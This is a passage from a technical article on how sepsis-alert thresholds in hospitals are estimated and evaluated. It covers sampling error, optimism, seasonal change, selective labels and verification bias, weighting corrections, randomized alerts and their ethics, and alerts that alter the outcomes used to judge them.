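Whittle and colleagues also point out that a threshold picked by a statistical rule would differ in another sample of the same patients. Suppose, using the bell-curve model from earlier, that many hospitals identical to the example hospital each choose the threshold that catches 60% of their own 400 cases. About 95% of these thresholds will be within an eighth of a standard deviation of the correct one. At the lower end of that range, the true sensitivity is 65% and the alert rate is 16.7%, compared with 55% and 11.5% at the upper end. Nurses at one hospital could therefore get 45% more alerts than nurses at another by chance alone.

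This kind of chance affects a threshold set by an alert budget much less, because the budget uses the scores of all 10,000 patients. If nothing changes, the future alert rate should be within about 0.7 percentage points of the target. But the hospital still knows its sensitivity only to within about 5 percentage points.

### Why the best threshold looks better than it is

Under some rules, the hospital picks the threshold with the best result in its records, such as the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that thresholds of 9 and 12 are equally good by this measure, because 5% of patients with sepsis and 5% of those without it score between them. Among 400 sepsis patients, about 20 should fall in that gap, but 15 or 25 would not be unusual. The threshold of 12 will tend to look better if there are 15, and the threshold of 9 if there are 25. The hospital then picks whichever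 looks better and reports a result that is partly due to chance, so the same result should not be expected in the next 400 patients.

Statisticians call the difference optimism. In the bell-curve model, searching all possible thresholds overstates the sum of sensitivity and specificity by only one or two points with 400 cases, but by roughly ten points with 20. Optimism is therefore a minor problem for a hospital-wide threshold but a serious one for a threshold set for a single ward. It also grows if the hospital trains the alert model on the same records, because a model has many more quantities to adjust than a threshold.

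The simplest remedy is to test the threshold on patients whose data weren't used to choose it. The example hospital could choose the threshold on the first four months and test it on the last two. This removes the optimism, but the margin of error would grow from 4.8 to 8.3 percentage points because the test period would contain only about 133 sepsis cases. The optimism also returns if the hospital adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result and then reports its performance on the same two months.

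The bootstrap lets the hospital use all its cases to choose the threshold. The hospital draws 10,000 admissions at random from its log, allowing repeats, and chooses a threshold on this sample by its usual rule. It then measures how much better that threshold performs on the sample than on the original log. The average difference over many draws estimates the optimism, which the hospital subtracts from its reported result. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) used 200 draws to correct their models' performance estimates in this way.

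However, all the draws come from the same six months, so the bootstrap can't reveal a change over time. Neither can a test on a random part of the log, as the Boston intensive care records showed. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, found that such tests tended to overstate later performance on other kinds of medical data too. They also found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account in testing.

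Testing on a later period is better, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold will last. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, built a model for four Oxford hospitals that predicts which patients will go home, die or move to another hospital in the next 24 hours. From two years of records, they kept a random fifth out of the main training and used it to set the threshold. Sensitivity for emergency patients was 61.6% in the following year and 50.1% in a further test from February 2021 to January 2022, after COVID-19 arrived. The data contained tens of thousands of discharges a year, so chance can't explain the drop.

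### Half a year without a winter

The silent test at Mass General Brigham ran from mid-March to the end of August, so it included almost no winter. Whether that matters depends on how much patients differ between seasons.

The frequency of sepsis may vary little by season. Andaluz Ojeda, Barrio Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Trends in the Chronobiology and Epidemiology of Sepsis Admissions*, examined 39,622 sepsis admissions in the Spanish region of Castilla y León over 21 years and found no regular yearly rhythm. *Light and the outcome of the critically ill* reports that sepsis accounted for 5.4% of admissions to eight intensive care units in summer and 7.1% in autumn. The autumn share was almost a third higher, but with about 600 sepsis cases in total, the seasonal variation could have been chance (p = 0.09). Such a pattern would be even harder to detect in a single hospital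 with 400 cases.

Illnesses that can resemble sepsis vary much more by season. *Seasonal mortality trends for hospitalised patients with acute kidney injury across England* reports 31,976 kidney-injury patients admitted with respiratory infections in 2017. Of these, 38.7% were admitted in winter and 17.1% in summer. Acute heart failure also peaks in winter. In *Environmental factors, winter respiratory infections and the seasonal variation in heart failure*, there were 1.81 times as many heart failure admissions in January as in August, even after the researchers excluded patients with respiratory infections.

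None of these studies measured alert rates, but a calculation shows how they could change with the season. Suppose the example hospital's log covers April to September, and 10% of its patients without sepsis have a respiratory infection or heart failure. If 40% of these patients set off a false alert, compared with 8.9% of the rest, the overall false-alert rate is 12%, as before. If their share doubles to 20% in winter, the false-alert rate rises to 15.1%. With the same base rate and sensitivity, the alert rate rises from 13.9% to 16.9%, and the PPV falls from 17.2% to 14.2%.

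The number of admissions doesn't measure how sick the patients are. *Trends in Hospitalization, Case Fatality, and Mortality for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in Portugal* cites a large Spanish study of respiratory patients in which admissions were highest in the cold season, but the share of patients who died was highest in the warmest months. One proposed reason is that the smaller group admitted in summer is frailer. In the heart failure study, however, the share who died did not vary with the season.

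Staffing also follows a yearly cycle, with new trainee doctors starting at US teaching hospitals around the beginning of July. If they order more tests than their predecessors did, a score that relies on test orders could rise. A log from January to June would miss their first months. The seasonal studies don't isolate this effect, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

Six months of data also can't distinguish a seasonal change from a lasting one. If alerts increase from October to December, the cause may be the season, a new laboratory routine or a change in coding. The English kidney study, for example, counted the fewest sepsis patients in winter and the most in autumn, but the coding of sepsis changed during the study period, so the researchers did not analyze the pattern.

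Seasonal changes do not necessarily make alerts worse. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a warning model in live hospital use. After the planned evaluation ended in January 2025, an informal check found stable performance through September.

### Long logs and recent logs

A longer log contains more cases, but on average they are less recent. If the example hospital uses a six-month log to set a threshold for the next six months, the middle of the log is six months before the middle of the period of use. With a two-year log, the gap is 15 months.

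Wei and colleagues compared different amounts of training data for the Oxford model, always testing on the same year. With one month of data, the AUROC was 8% lower for planned admissions and 5% lower for emergencies than with 24 months. With 12 months, it was less than 1% lower. They also trained on 12-month periods ending as much as a year before the test began. Using data that were a year older lowered the AUROC by only about 1%.

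This favors longer logs, at least up to a year, but the result doesn't transfer directly to sepsis alerts. The Oxford data included almost 4,000 emergency discharges each month, about ten times as many events as the example hospital has in six months. But the Oxford model had to learn how to use 200 features, whereas a threshold is a single number. The comparison also measured how well the model ranked patients, not how a fixed threshold performed.

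Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison on six medical data sources, including intensive care records, cancer registries and chest X-rays. They trained one set of models on the latest four periods (years or months, depending on the source) and another on all past data. The models trained on all past data generally held up better as they aged. For the intensive care, liver transplant and X-ray data, this was probably because they had more patients to learn from, since the advantage largely disappeared when the researchers cut the full history down to the size of the recent sample.

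National COVID-19 data were the exception: models trained on only the latest four months did better than models also trained on older data, no matter how long ago they had been trained. With 941,140 patients and few features, even four months provided plenty of data, and the disease and its treatment were changing fast. In the lung cancer registry, training only on recent years carried a different risk. Models trained this way relied on features that the registry had introduced in 1988, and they lost accuracy when it removed those features in 2003. Models also trained on earlier years avoided this loss.

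For the example hospital, a rough calculation can weigh the two sources of error against each other. The hospital has about 67 sepsis cases a month. Suppose the threshold's true sensitivity rises or falls steadily by $d$ percentage points a year, and the hospital uses the average from an $m$-month log as its forecast for the next six months. The typical error of the forecast, in percentage points, is

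$$\sqrt{\frac{36}{m} + \left(d \cdot \frac{m+6}{24}\right)^2}$$

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the log gets longer. The second is the change between the middle of the log and the middle of the period of use.

| Yearly change in sensitivity | 6-month log | 12-month log | 24-month log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 points | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
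| 10 points | 5.6 | 7.7 | 12.6 |

A six-month log is better than a twelve-month one if sensitivity changes by more than about 3 points a year. Real changes are often sudden, though, and the formula ignores seasons, which a six-month log only partly covers. Even so, the formula shows that no length is best for every hospital. A smaller hospital, with fewer cases a month, would need a longer log to reach the same precision.

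The hospital can use different lengths of data for different estimates. One month of 1,667 admissions gives the alert rate to within 1.7 points, so the hospital can reasonably estimate the alert rate from recent weeks and the sensitivity from a longer period. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, mention a similar compromise for models of patient survival, which uses all the data to build the model and only recent data to set the overall level of risk. They think the usual choice between adding new data to the old and using only the new is arbitrary, and that neither option is likely to be the best.

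Another compromise is to keep old records but give them less weight. Elayan and colleagues tried this on 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest within 90 days of leaving the hospital. They split the patients by age to imitate a change in case mix, and weighted each "old" patient by similarity to the "new" ones. They measured each model's calibration slope, which is 1 for an ideal model and lower if the predicted risks are too extreme. When the two groups overlapped in age and new patients were scarce, weighting gave a slope of 0.98, better than using all records equally or only the new ones. With enough new patients, a model trained on them alone did slightly better than the weighted one (0.95 against 0.92).

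When the age groups did not overlap, patients in the old data received almost no weight, and with few new patients the slope was only 0.77. Weighting also assumes that patients with the same features still have the same risk, so it can't correct a log recorded before testing or treatment changed.

### Would a year or more of data be enough?

A full year of logs would double the example hospital's sepsis cases to 800 and reduce the margin of error on its sensitivity from 4.8 to 3.4 percentage points. It would also include every season, which is probably the best reason to prefer twelve months to six. But it would include each season only once, so the hospital could not tell a typical winter from an unusually bad one.

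Collecting data for longer helps less with small groups. A ward with 20 sepsis cases every six months would need more than nine years to reach a 5-point margin, and the meaning of the records can change in that time. In Castilla y León, yearly sepsis admissions rose from 380 in 2001 to 4,164 in 2021, and Andaluz Ojeda and colleagues think that better recognition and new coding practices explain part of the increase. Pooling records from several hospitals would provide enough cases sooner, but the same threshold can perform very differently from one hospital to another.

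A long log also hides recent trends. Jenkins and colleagues note that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model built on those years will be calibrated to the middle of the period. Suppose the example hospital's base rate rises from 3% to 5% over two years. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the two-year log would show an average base rate of 4% and a PPV of about 17%, but the current PPV would be 21%. If the hospital also updated the model during those years, the log would mix scores that mean different things.

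A longer log also does not supply outcomes that nobody recorded. Another year of the same records would narrow the margin of error around the sensitivity estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong.

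## Outcomes the old threshold left unrecorded

The fourth premise is that staff recorded outcomes whether or not an alert fired. This is difficult to ensure for sepsis, because staff look for it mainly in patients who worry them, and an alert is one reason to worry. If the hospital was already using alerts when it collected its log, it probably recorded outcomes more completely for patients above the old threshold than for those below it.

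Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they exist only for people whom an earlier decision singled out. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues use bail as an example in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. D’Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: the data for evaluating a new system come from the system people hope to improve.

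A closely related problem, known in medicine as verification bias, arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients with a positive test, which distorts estimates of the test's accuracy. The statisticians Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

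### A sensitivity of 75% instead of 60%

Suppose the example hospital was already using the threshold during the six months it logged. Staff investigated all 1,392 flagged patients and found the 240 with sepsis. Another 160 patients had sepsis without an alert, and staff recognized it in half of them. The other 80 left the hospital or died with some other diagnosis.

The log now contains 320 sepsis cases instead of 400. The base rate calculated from it is therefore 3.2% instead of 4%, and the sensitivity is 75% (240/320) instead of 60%. The specificity is still about 88%, because adding the 80 unrecorded sepsis cases to the 9,600 patients without sepsis changes it little. The PPV is still 17.2%, because staff investigated every alert.

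If staff recognize a share $r$ of the cases that trigger no alert, then

$$\text{recorded sensitivity} = \frac{Se}{Se + r\,(1-Se)}$$

The log would show a sensitivity of 94% with $r$ at 10% and 100% with $r$ at zero. The software therefore appears more sensitive when staff are worse at spotting sepsis without help.

The same error can hide unequal care. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies data in which untested patients count as healthy and some groups get fewer tests than others. Suppose the alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of two groups, and staff recognize three-quarters of the missed cases in one group but only a quarter in the other. The sensitivity calculated from the log would be 67% for the group that staff watch closely and 86% for the group they overlook, so a hospital checking its alerts for fairness would worry about the wrong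 group.

Studies of diagnostic tests often leave out patients who never had the confirmatory test instead of counting them as healthy, which produces a different error. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%.

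The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. On that assumption, an estimated 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans (50/75) and 50 of the 400 with normal scans (5/40) would have cancer. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. If the clinic had instead counted everyone without a biopsy as healthy, as an alert log does, the specificity would have been 89%, close to the corrected figure. But the sensitivity would still have been 91%, so a plausible specificity is not evidence that the sensitivity is right.

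### Raising the threshold and lowering it

The missing outcomes affect some decisions more than others. The next table compares the old threshold with thresholds half a standard deviation above and below it, using the bell-curve model. For this comparison, staff are assumed to recognize half of the cases below the old threshold, whatever the patient's score.

| | Alerts | Cases caught: true | In the log | PPV: true | In the log | Sensitivity: true | In the log |
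|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 612 | 161 | 161 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 40% | 50% |
| Old threshold | 1,392 | 240 | 240 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 60% | 75% |
| Lower threshold | 2,709 | 310 | 275 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 77% | 86% |

The log gives the correct PPV for the higher threshold, because staff had already investigated everyone who would still trigger an alert. The hospital can also see that this threshold would catch 161 of the 240 cases its alerts now catch, or 67%, but it can't tell what share of all sepsis cases those 161 represent.

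The log understates the benefit of lowering the threshold. The change would add 1,317 alerts and catch 70 more cases, or 19 extra alerts per extra case. But staff recognized only 35 of these 70 patients, so the ratio calculated from the log is 38. A hospital willing to accept 25 extra alerts per extra case would therefore wrongly reject the lower threshold. If staff had investigated only flagged patients, the log would show 1,317 extra alerts and no extra cases. Records made under a threshold therefore tend to make keeping or raising it look better than lowering it.

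A strict threshold can leave many cases unrecorded. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a planning example from a children's hospital in Toronto, comparing several thresholds for a hypothetical model in a group of 930 with 205 cases. A threshold of 0.586 catches 39 cases with 72 alerts, and a threshold of 0.192 catches 154 cases with 494 alerts. The comparison is possible because all 205 outcomes are known. If the hospital had used 0.586 and investigated only the alerts, its log would contain those 39 cases and omit the 115 others that the lower threshold would have caught.

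Even the PPV is reliable only if staff investigate all alerts or choose among them without using other information about the patient. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes this point about tests in general. Suppose nurses have time to check half of the 1,392 alerts, choose the patients who look most ill, and find 200 of the 240 cases. The PPV among checked patients is 29%. If the hospital counts the unchecked patients as healthy, the PPV across all alerts is 14%. The true PPV of 17.2% lies between these figures, but the hospital cannot tell where.

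### When doctors test on suspicion

The patients whom doctors tested without an alert are not enough to repair the log. Suppose doctors tested 400 of the 8,608 unflagged patients and found the 80 recognized cases. The rate among those tested would be 20%, higher than the 17.2% among flagged patients, so a low score would seem more dangerous than a high one if we judged by tested patients alone.

If the hospital applied the Begg–Greenes correction and assumed the same 20% rate for all unflagged patients, it would estimate 1,722 missed cases and a sensitivity of 12%. The true sensitivity is 60%, and counting untested patients as healthy gives 75%. The correction fails because doctors chose those 400 patients for reasons the score doesn't capture, such as confusion or a worried family.

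Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal of this kind in heart patients. They trained three neural networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients at a US hospital who had undergone catheterization, in which doctors examine the heart's arteries from the inside. The networks learned to predict which of these patients needed a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterized patients, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77. They then used the same scores to predict death and other serious cardiac events within 30 days in 65,854 visits without catheterization or a stress test. There the AUROC was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

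The two figures refer to different outcomes, so the drop between them is not a clean measurement. But an AUROC below 0.5 means higher scores went with lower risk, and Schubert and colleagues have a convincing explanation. Some blocked arteries don't show on an ECG. Doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else alarms them, so the catheterized patients with normal ECGs are often seriously ill. A network given only the ECG then learns to treat some normal ECGs as a danger sign.

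To test this, the researchers trained more networks on a Chinese dataset. A network trained to recognize fully blocked arteries, which tend to show on the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.71 for later events in the untested Americans. One trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.31. Sepsis scores use vital signs, laboratory results and many other inputs, so more of the disease should show in their data, and the distortion is probably smaller.

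### The overlap condition

To correct for missing outcomes by weighting, a hospital lets each patient with a known outcome stand for similar patients without one. If staff investigated one in four patients of some kind, each of those investigated counts as four. This requires that staff investigated at least some patients of every kind. With $D = 1$ if a patient's outcome is on record, the condition is

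$$P(D=1 \mid X=x) > 0 \quad \text{for every patient profile } x$$

Statisticians call this overlap or positivity. Where it fails, a model has to extrapolate from other kinds of patients, and the result may be incorrect, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018).

If staff investigate only flagged patients, a fixed threshold breaks the condition that every patient must have some chance of a recorded outcome. That chance is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the inverse-probability weight for a patient below it would be 1/0, which is undefined.

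At most hospitals, doctors also test some patients without an alert, so overlap may hold. But weighting also requires that, among patients with the same recorded features, doctors' choice of whom to test does not depend on anything else that predicts sepsis. Good doctors are unlikely to meet this requirement, because they also consider signs that the record omits. A hospital therefore tends to have no outcomes below the threshold if its doctors test only after an alert, or unrepresentative ones if they also use their own judgment.

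### Weighting for missing outcomes and new patients together

A hospital that wants to use its threshold on different patients has to correct for the missing outcomes and the new case mix at once. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, work out when this is possible. They start from an old population with some recorded outcomes and a new one with none, and they make four assumptions:

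1. In the old population, patients with the same features $X$ were equally likely to have a recorded outcome whether or not they had the disease.
2. The risk for given features is the same in both populations, which makes the change a covariate shift.
3. Every kind of patient in the old population had at least some minimum chance of a recorded outcome.
4. No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common in the new population as in the old.

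Let $L$ be the penalty for the model's error on one patient, and $c(X)$ the chance that a patient with features $X$ had a recorded outcome in the old population. Each patient with a recorded outcome gets the weight

$$w(X) = \frac{\text{frequency of } X \text{ in the new population}}{c(X) \times \text{frequency of } X \text{ in the old population}}$$

The average penalty in the new population is then the average of $w(X)\,D\,L$ over the old population, where patients without a recorded outcome count as zero. Suppose patients on chemotherapy made up 10% of the old admissions, staff recorded outcomes for a quarter of them, and such patients make up 20% of the new admissions. Each old chemotherapy patient with a recorded outcome gets a weight of (0.20/0.10) × (1/0.25), or 8. If $L$ is 1 for a septic patient without an alert and 0 for everyone else, the average penalty is the share of new admissions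 who would be septic but get no alert.

Large weights make this average unstable because a few patients can dominate it. Ulichney and Coston therefore also train a model to predict the penalty from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the new patients and use the weighted formula only to correct the model's errors. The remaining bias depends on the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the predictions, so it is small if both are roughly right.

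The researchers tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital with a typical mix of ages and ethnic groups. They used three other hospitals as new populations: one with younger patients and more Black patients, one with more white patients, and one with older patients. The patients' features were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so they would know the right answer. They gave older patients a higher risk and made their outcomes less likely to be recorded, while keeping the overall share of recorded outcomes near 30%.

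Correcting for both the different patients and the missing outcomes gave the least bias at all three new hospitals. Correcting only for the different patients overstated the model's error, and the overstatement grew as the recording of outcomes depended more on age. Correcting only for missing outcomes worked when the population stayed the same but not at the new hospitals. The combined method had a smaller advantage in the typical size of its estimation error, which includes random scatter as well as bias. On that measure, one of the simpler corrections did about as well at each of two hospitals, and the results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

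The simulated selection was also mild. Under Ulichney and Coston's formula, patients in their eighties had about a 24% chance of a recorded outcome at the strongest setting, not far below the average of 30%, and no patient's chance could fall below 5%. At the example hospital, 86% of admissions are below the threshold, and they have no chance of a recorded outcome if staff investigate only alerts.

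A further experiment used real outcomes, such as a troponin level above 1.0 ng/mL, a sign of heart muscle damage. These outcomes are recorded only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods sometimes gave different estimates of the model's error. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, correcting only for missing outcomes gave a much lower estimate at two hospitals than the combined method did. The results for untested patients are unknown, so the experiment can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

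In a separate simulation, the researchers let an unrecorded factor influence both the outcome and whether the outcome was recorded. All the methods became more biased as this factor grew stronger. The combined method tolerated a weak factor, but a hospital can't determine from its data how strong such a factor is among its own patients.

### Retraining on flagged patients

The missing outcomes do more damage if the hospital also retrains its model on the outcomes it did record. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a decision-maker who sees an outcome only if the score reaches a fixed threshold, and who trains the next model on those outcomes. The paper proves with a very small example that the result can be as wrong as the model allows.

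In the example, a patient's only feature $x$ is either −1 or 1. Nine in ten patients have $x = -1$, and all patients have the disease. The model's score is $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and some maximum $B$, and its predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. Raising $\theta$ raises the predicted risk for patients with $x = 1$ and lowers it for the rest.

If all the outcomes were known, the best choice for this simple model would be $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a risk of 50%. Any higher value makes the predictions worse for 90% of patients. But suppose the model starts with $\theta$ above 0 and the threshold is a score of 0. Only patients with $x = 1$ reach the threshold. They all have the disease, so retraining on them pushes $\theta$ up to $B$, the opposite end of its range from the best value. With $B = 5$, the model gives these patients a risk of 99.3% and the other 90% a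 risk of 0.7%, although both groups are equally ill.

In this example, the patients don't change and the data are unlimited, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes. The example shows that the worst case is possible, but not that it is likely. A real model has many more parameters, and some patients above a real threshold are healthy.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to train on the worst case instead of ignoring the patients without outcomes. Suppose the decision-maker knows that the risk for features $x$ lies between a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$. For each patient without an outcome, the method uses a penalty at least as large as the average penalty under any risk between these limits. For a logistic model, the distance between the resulting parameters and those from complete data is then at most

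$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)\,(u(X)-l(X))\big]$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the outcome is recorded, $R$ is the largest possible size of a patient's features, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the penalty rises as the parameters move away from their best values. This limit applies to one round of retraining, and it shrinks if more outcomes are recorded or if the limits on the risk are closer together.

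To narrow the limits, the researchers assume that similar patients have similar risks. In the bell-curve model, patients at the example hospital's threshold have a risk of 7.4%. If risk can change by at most 10 percentage points per standard deviation of the score, patients half a standard deviation below the threshold have a risk between 2.4% and 12.4%. A full standard deviation below, the range is 0% to 17.4%, which is too wide to be much use.

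They tested this on simulated loans, where a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. Over 400 rounds of retraining, their method stayed closer to the model trained on complete data than retraining on accepted applicants did. An estimator from the same family as Ulichney and Coston's diverged, possibly because fixed thresholds violate its assumptions. In the main tests, however, the researchers were assumed to know how fast the risk can change, which can't be estimated from accepted cases alone. In another experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

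### Five remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Nobody benefits from alerts while it lasts | Staff recognize sepsis equally well at every score |
| Random review below the threshold | Staff time and extra tests | The review can tell who has sepsis |
| Randomized thresholds | Extra alerts, or withheld ones | Staff treat a random alert like any other |
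| Inverse weighting of the old log | Almost none | Overlap holds, and recorded features explain whom staff tested |
| Bounds | Wide ranges instead of one answer | A limit on the risk of untested patients |

In silent mode, the software stores scores without showing them, so alerts no longer affect which patients staff investigate. If staff recognize half of all sepsis cases on their own, whatever the score, a silent log of the example hospital has 200 cases, 120 of them above the threshold. The sensitivity of 60% is correct, but the PPV is 120/1,392, or 8.6%, half its true value, because staff no longer investigate everyone above the threshold. If staff recognize high-scoring patients more easily, the measured sensitivity is too high, though probably by less than with live alerts.

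According to Yan and colleagues, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If staff recognize only half of the sepsis cases, the example hospital needs about eleven months of silent data to estimate the alert's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, twice as long as with complete records. A silent trial is easiest before the first launch, because running one later means switching off alerts that staff may have come to rely on.

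In a random review, the hospital leaves its alerts on and checks a random sample of the unflagged patients who have no sepsis diagnosis. The example hospital has 8,528 such patients, 80 of whom have unrecognized sepsis. A review of 500 would find about five of them, but could find as few as one or as many as nine by chance, so the estimated sensitivity could be anywhere from 51% to 71%. Reviewing 2,000 would narrow that range to 56% to 65%. Reviewing charts is inexpensive, but it can miss an infection for which nobody tested. An examination with blood tests could detect such an infection, but it has to happen during the patient's stay.

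Cronin and Vickers show how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few such patients. In their cancer example, 40 people with normal scans had biopsies. Finding one missed cancer among them instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test, mostly people with high results. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people with complete outcomes would have been about as precise.

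If a hospital withholds some alerts at random, it can record outcomes that those alerts might have prevented it from seeing, and weight them by the known chance of withholding. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated this for software that advises doctors against laboratory tests with predictable results. When an alert succeeds, the doctor cancels the test and its result is never recorded. The remaining tests are harder to predict, so the software's AUROC looks up to 20% lower than it is. The researchers withheld 5% of alerts at random and gave each of those patients a weight of 20. On average this recovered the true AUROC, although the estimates became less precise as the withheld share shrank.

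Corbin and colleagues considered estimating how often doctors follow the advice and using that estimate for the weights. They rejected the idea because doctors' decisions probably depend on facts that the record doesn't contain. With a random draw, the hospital knows the probability because the hospital set it.

For sepsis, an alert leads to a recorded outcome instead of removing one, so the hospital needs extra alerts below the threshold. It could send alerts for a random 30% of the 1,317 patients within half a standard deviation below it. This would add about two alerts a day and find about 21 cases, or between 14 and 28 allowing for chance. The hospital would then estimate that the lower threshold needs 14 to 28 extra alerts per extra case, a rough range that includes the true figure of 19 and excludes the 38 in the old log.

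A hospital could also start with a low threshold and raise it later, since a log made under a low threshold can be used to judge every higher one. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) proves that, in a simple case that ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. At the example hospital, however, starting half a standard deviation lower would mean 15 alerts a day instead of seven or eight, and staff who learn to ignore alerts in the first months may go on ignoring them.

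Without new data, the hospital can use weighting or bounds. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a single estimate requires overlap and that no unrecorded factors influenced selection. If either condition fails, the data give only a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives such ranges when unrecorded factors influence both the decision and the outcome.

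The ranges can be very wide. The example hospital knows of 80 cases that triggered no alert, so its sensitivity is at most 75%. If every other unflagged patient had sepsis, the sensitivity would be 3%. If the hospital assumes that no unflagged group has a higher risk than patients at the threshold, it missed at most about 640 cases, and its sensitivity is at least 27%. A range of 27% to 75% is too wide to determine where to put the threshold, but it gives managers a reason not to quote the 75%.

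Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. Some doctors order blood cultures far more readily than others, so more of their patients have recorded outcomes. A hospital could judge thresholds on those patients if they resemble the patients of doctors who test less often. This may be true of emergency doctors on rotating shifts, but not of an oncologist and a surgeon.

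### The ethics of randomizing alerts

Withholding alerts raises different ethical problems from adding them. If the example hospital withheld 5% of its alerts at random, about 70 patients in six months would go without one, and 12 of them would have sepsis. Some might get antibiotics hours later. A hospital that only wants to know what happens below its threshold doesn't need to take this risk, because it already investigates everyone above the threshold. The case for withholding alerts is stronger when the hospital wants to know whether alerts help patients at all.

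Random alerts below the threshold don't withhold care from anyone, and they lead to earlier care for some patients. But most of the patients who receive them don't have sepsis, so they may have blood draws or antibiotics they don't need, and the nurse who checks them has less time for others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving every patient the same definitive test may not be clinically or ethically appropriate. For sepsis, a bedside check and a lactate test are easier to justify than antibiotics for everyone in the sample.

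The best argument for randomizing near the threshold is that the hospital doesn't know exactly where the threshold should be. Patients just above and just below it have almost the same risk, and which of them trigger an alert depends partly on chance in the original log. A random draw treats them no more arbitrarily than the fixed threshold does, and it produces evidence that can improve the threshold for later patients. The argument weakens farther from the threshold, because it would be hard to defend withholding an alert from a patient with a very high score or sending a full response team to one with a very low score.

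Patients in an emergency department often can't consent to such a scheme, so an ethics committee would have to decide whether it counts as quality improvement or research. The committee could require that doctors remain free to test any patient who worries them, even without an alert. It could also set the number of extra alerts in advance and ask for results by patient group, because groups in which staff often overlook sepsis have the most to gain from the extra checks.

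## Alerts that change the outcomes they are judged by

The fifth premise is that the alerts did not change the outcomes in the log. Hospitals install alerts to change outcomes, so the premise fails whenever the alerts work. If an alert leads to antibiotics soon enough, an infection may never damage the patient's organs, and the log will contain an alert with no sepsis after it.

If an alert prompts treatment that prevents sepsis, the log correctly shows that the patient did not have it, and a chart review would find nothing more. This differs from a missing outcome, in which a patient had sepsis that nobody recognized, though someone who examined the patient in time could have recorded it. To judge the alert, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without it. Statisticians call this the counterfactual outcome, and nobody can observe it for a patient whose alert prompted treatment.

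### Prevented cases and created ones

Suppose the example hospital's alerts were live during the six months, and that 240 flagged patients and 160 unflagged ones would have developed sepsis without the alerts. Early treatment prevents 72 of the 240 cases. The log then contains 168 true alerts out of 1,392, so the PPV is 12.1% instead of 17.2%, and the sensitivity appears to be 168/328, or 51%, instead of 60%.

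The missing outcomes from the fourth premise have the opposite effect on sensitivity. If half of the 160 unflagged cases also go unrecorded, the apparent sensitivity is 168/248, or 68%. With $q$ for the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents and $r$ for the share of unflagged cases that staff recognize,

$$\text{recorded sensitivity} = \frac{(1-q)\,Se}{(1-q)\,Se + r\,(1-Se)}$$

The two errors cancel if $r = 1-q$. If treatment prevented 30% of the flagged cases and staff overlooked 30% of the unflagged ones, the sensitivity calculated from the log would be exactly 60%, even though 120 of the 400 cases would be missing. The PPV would still be too low.

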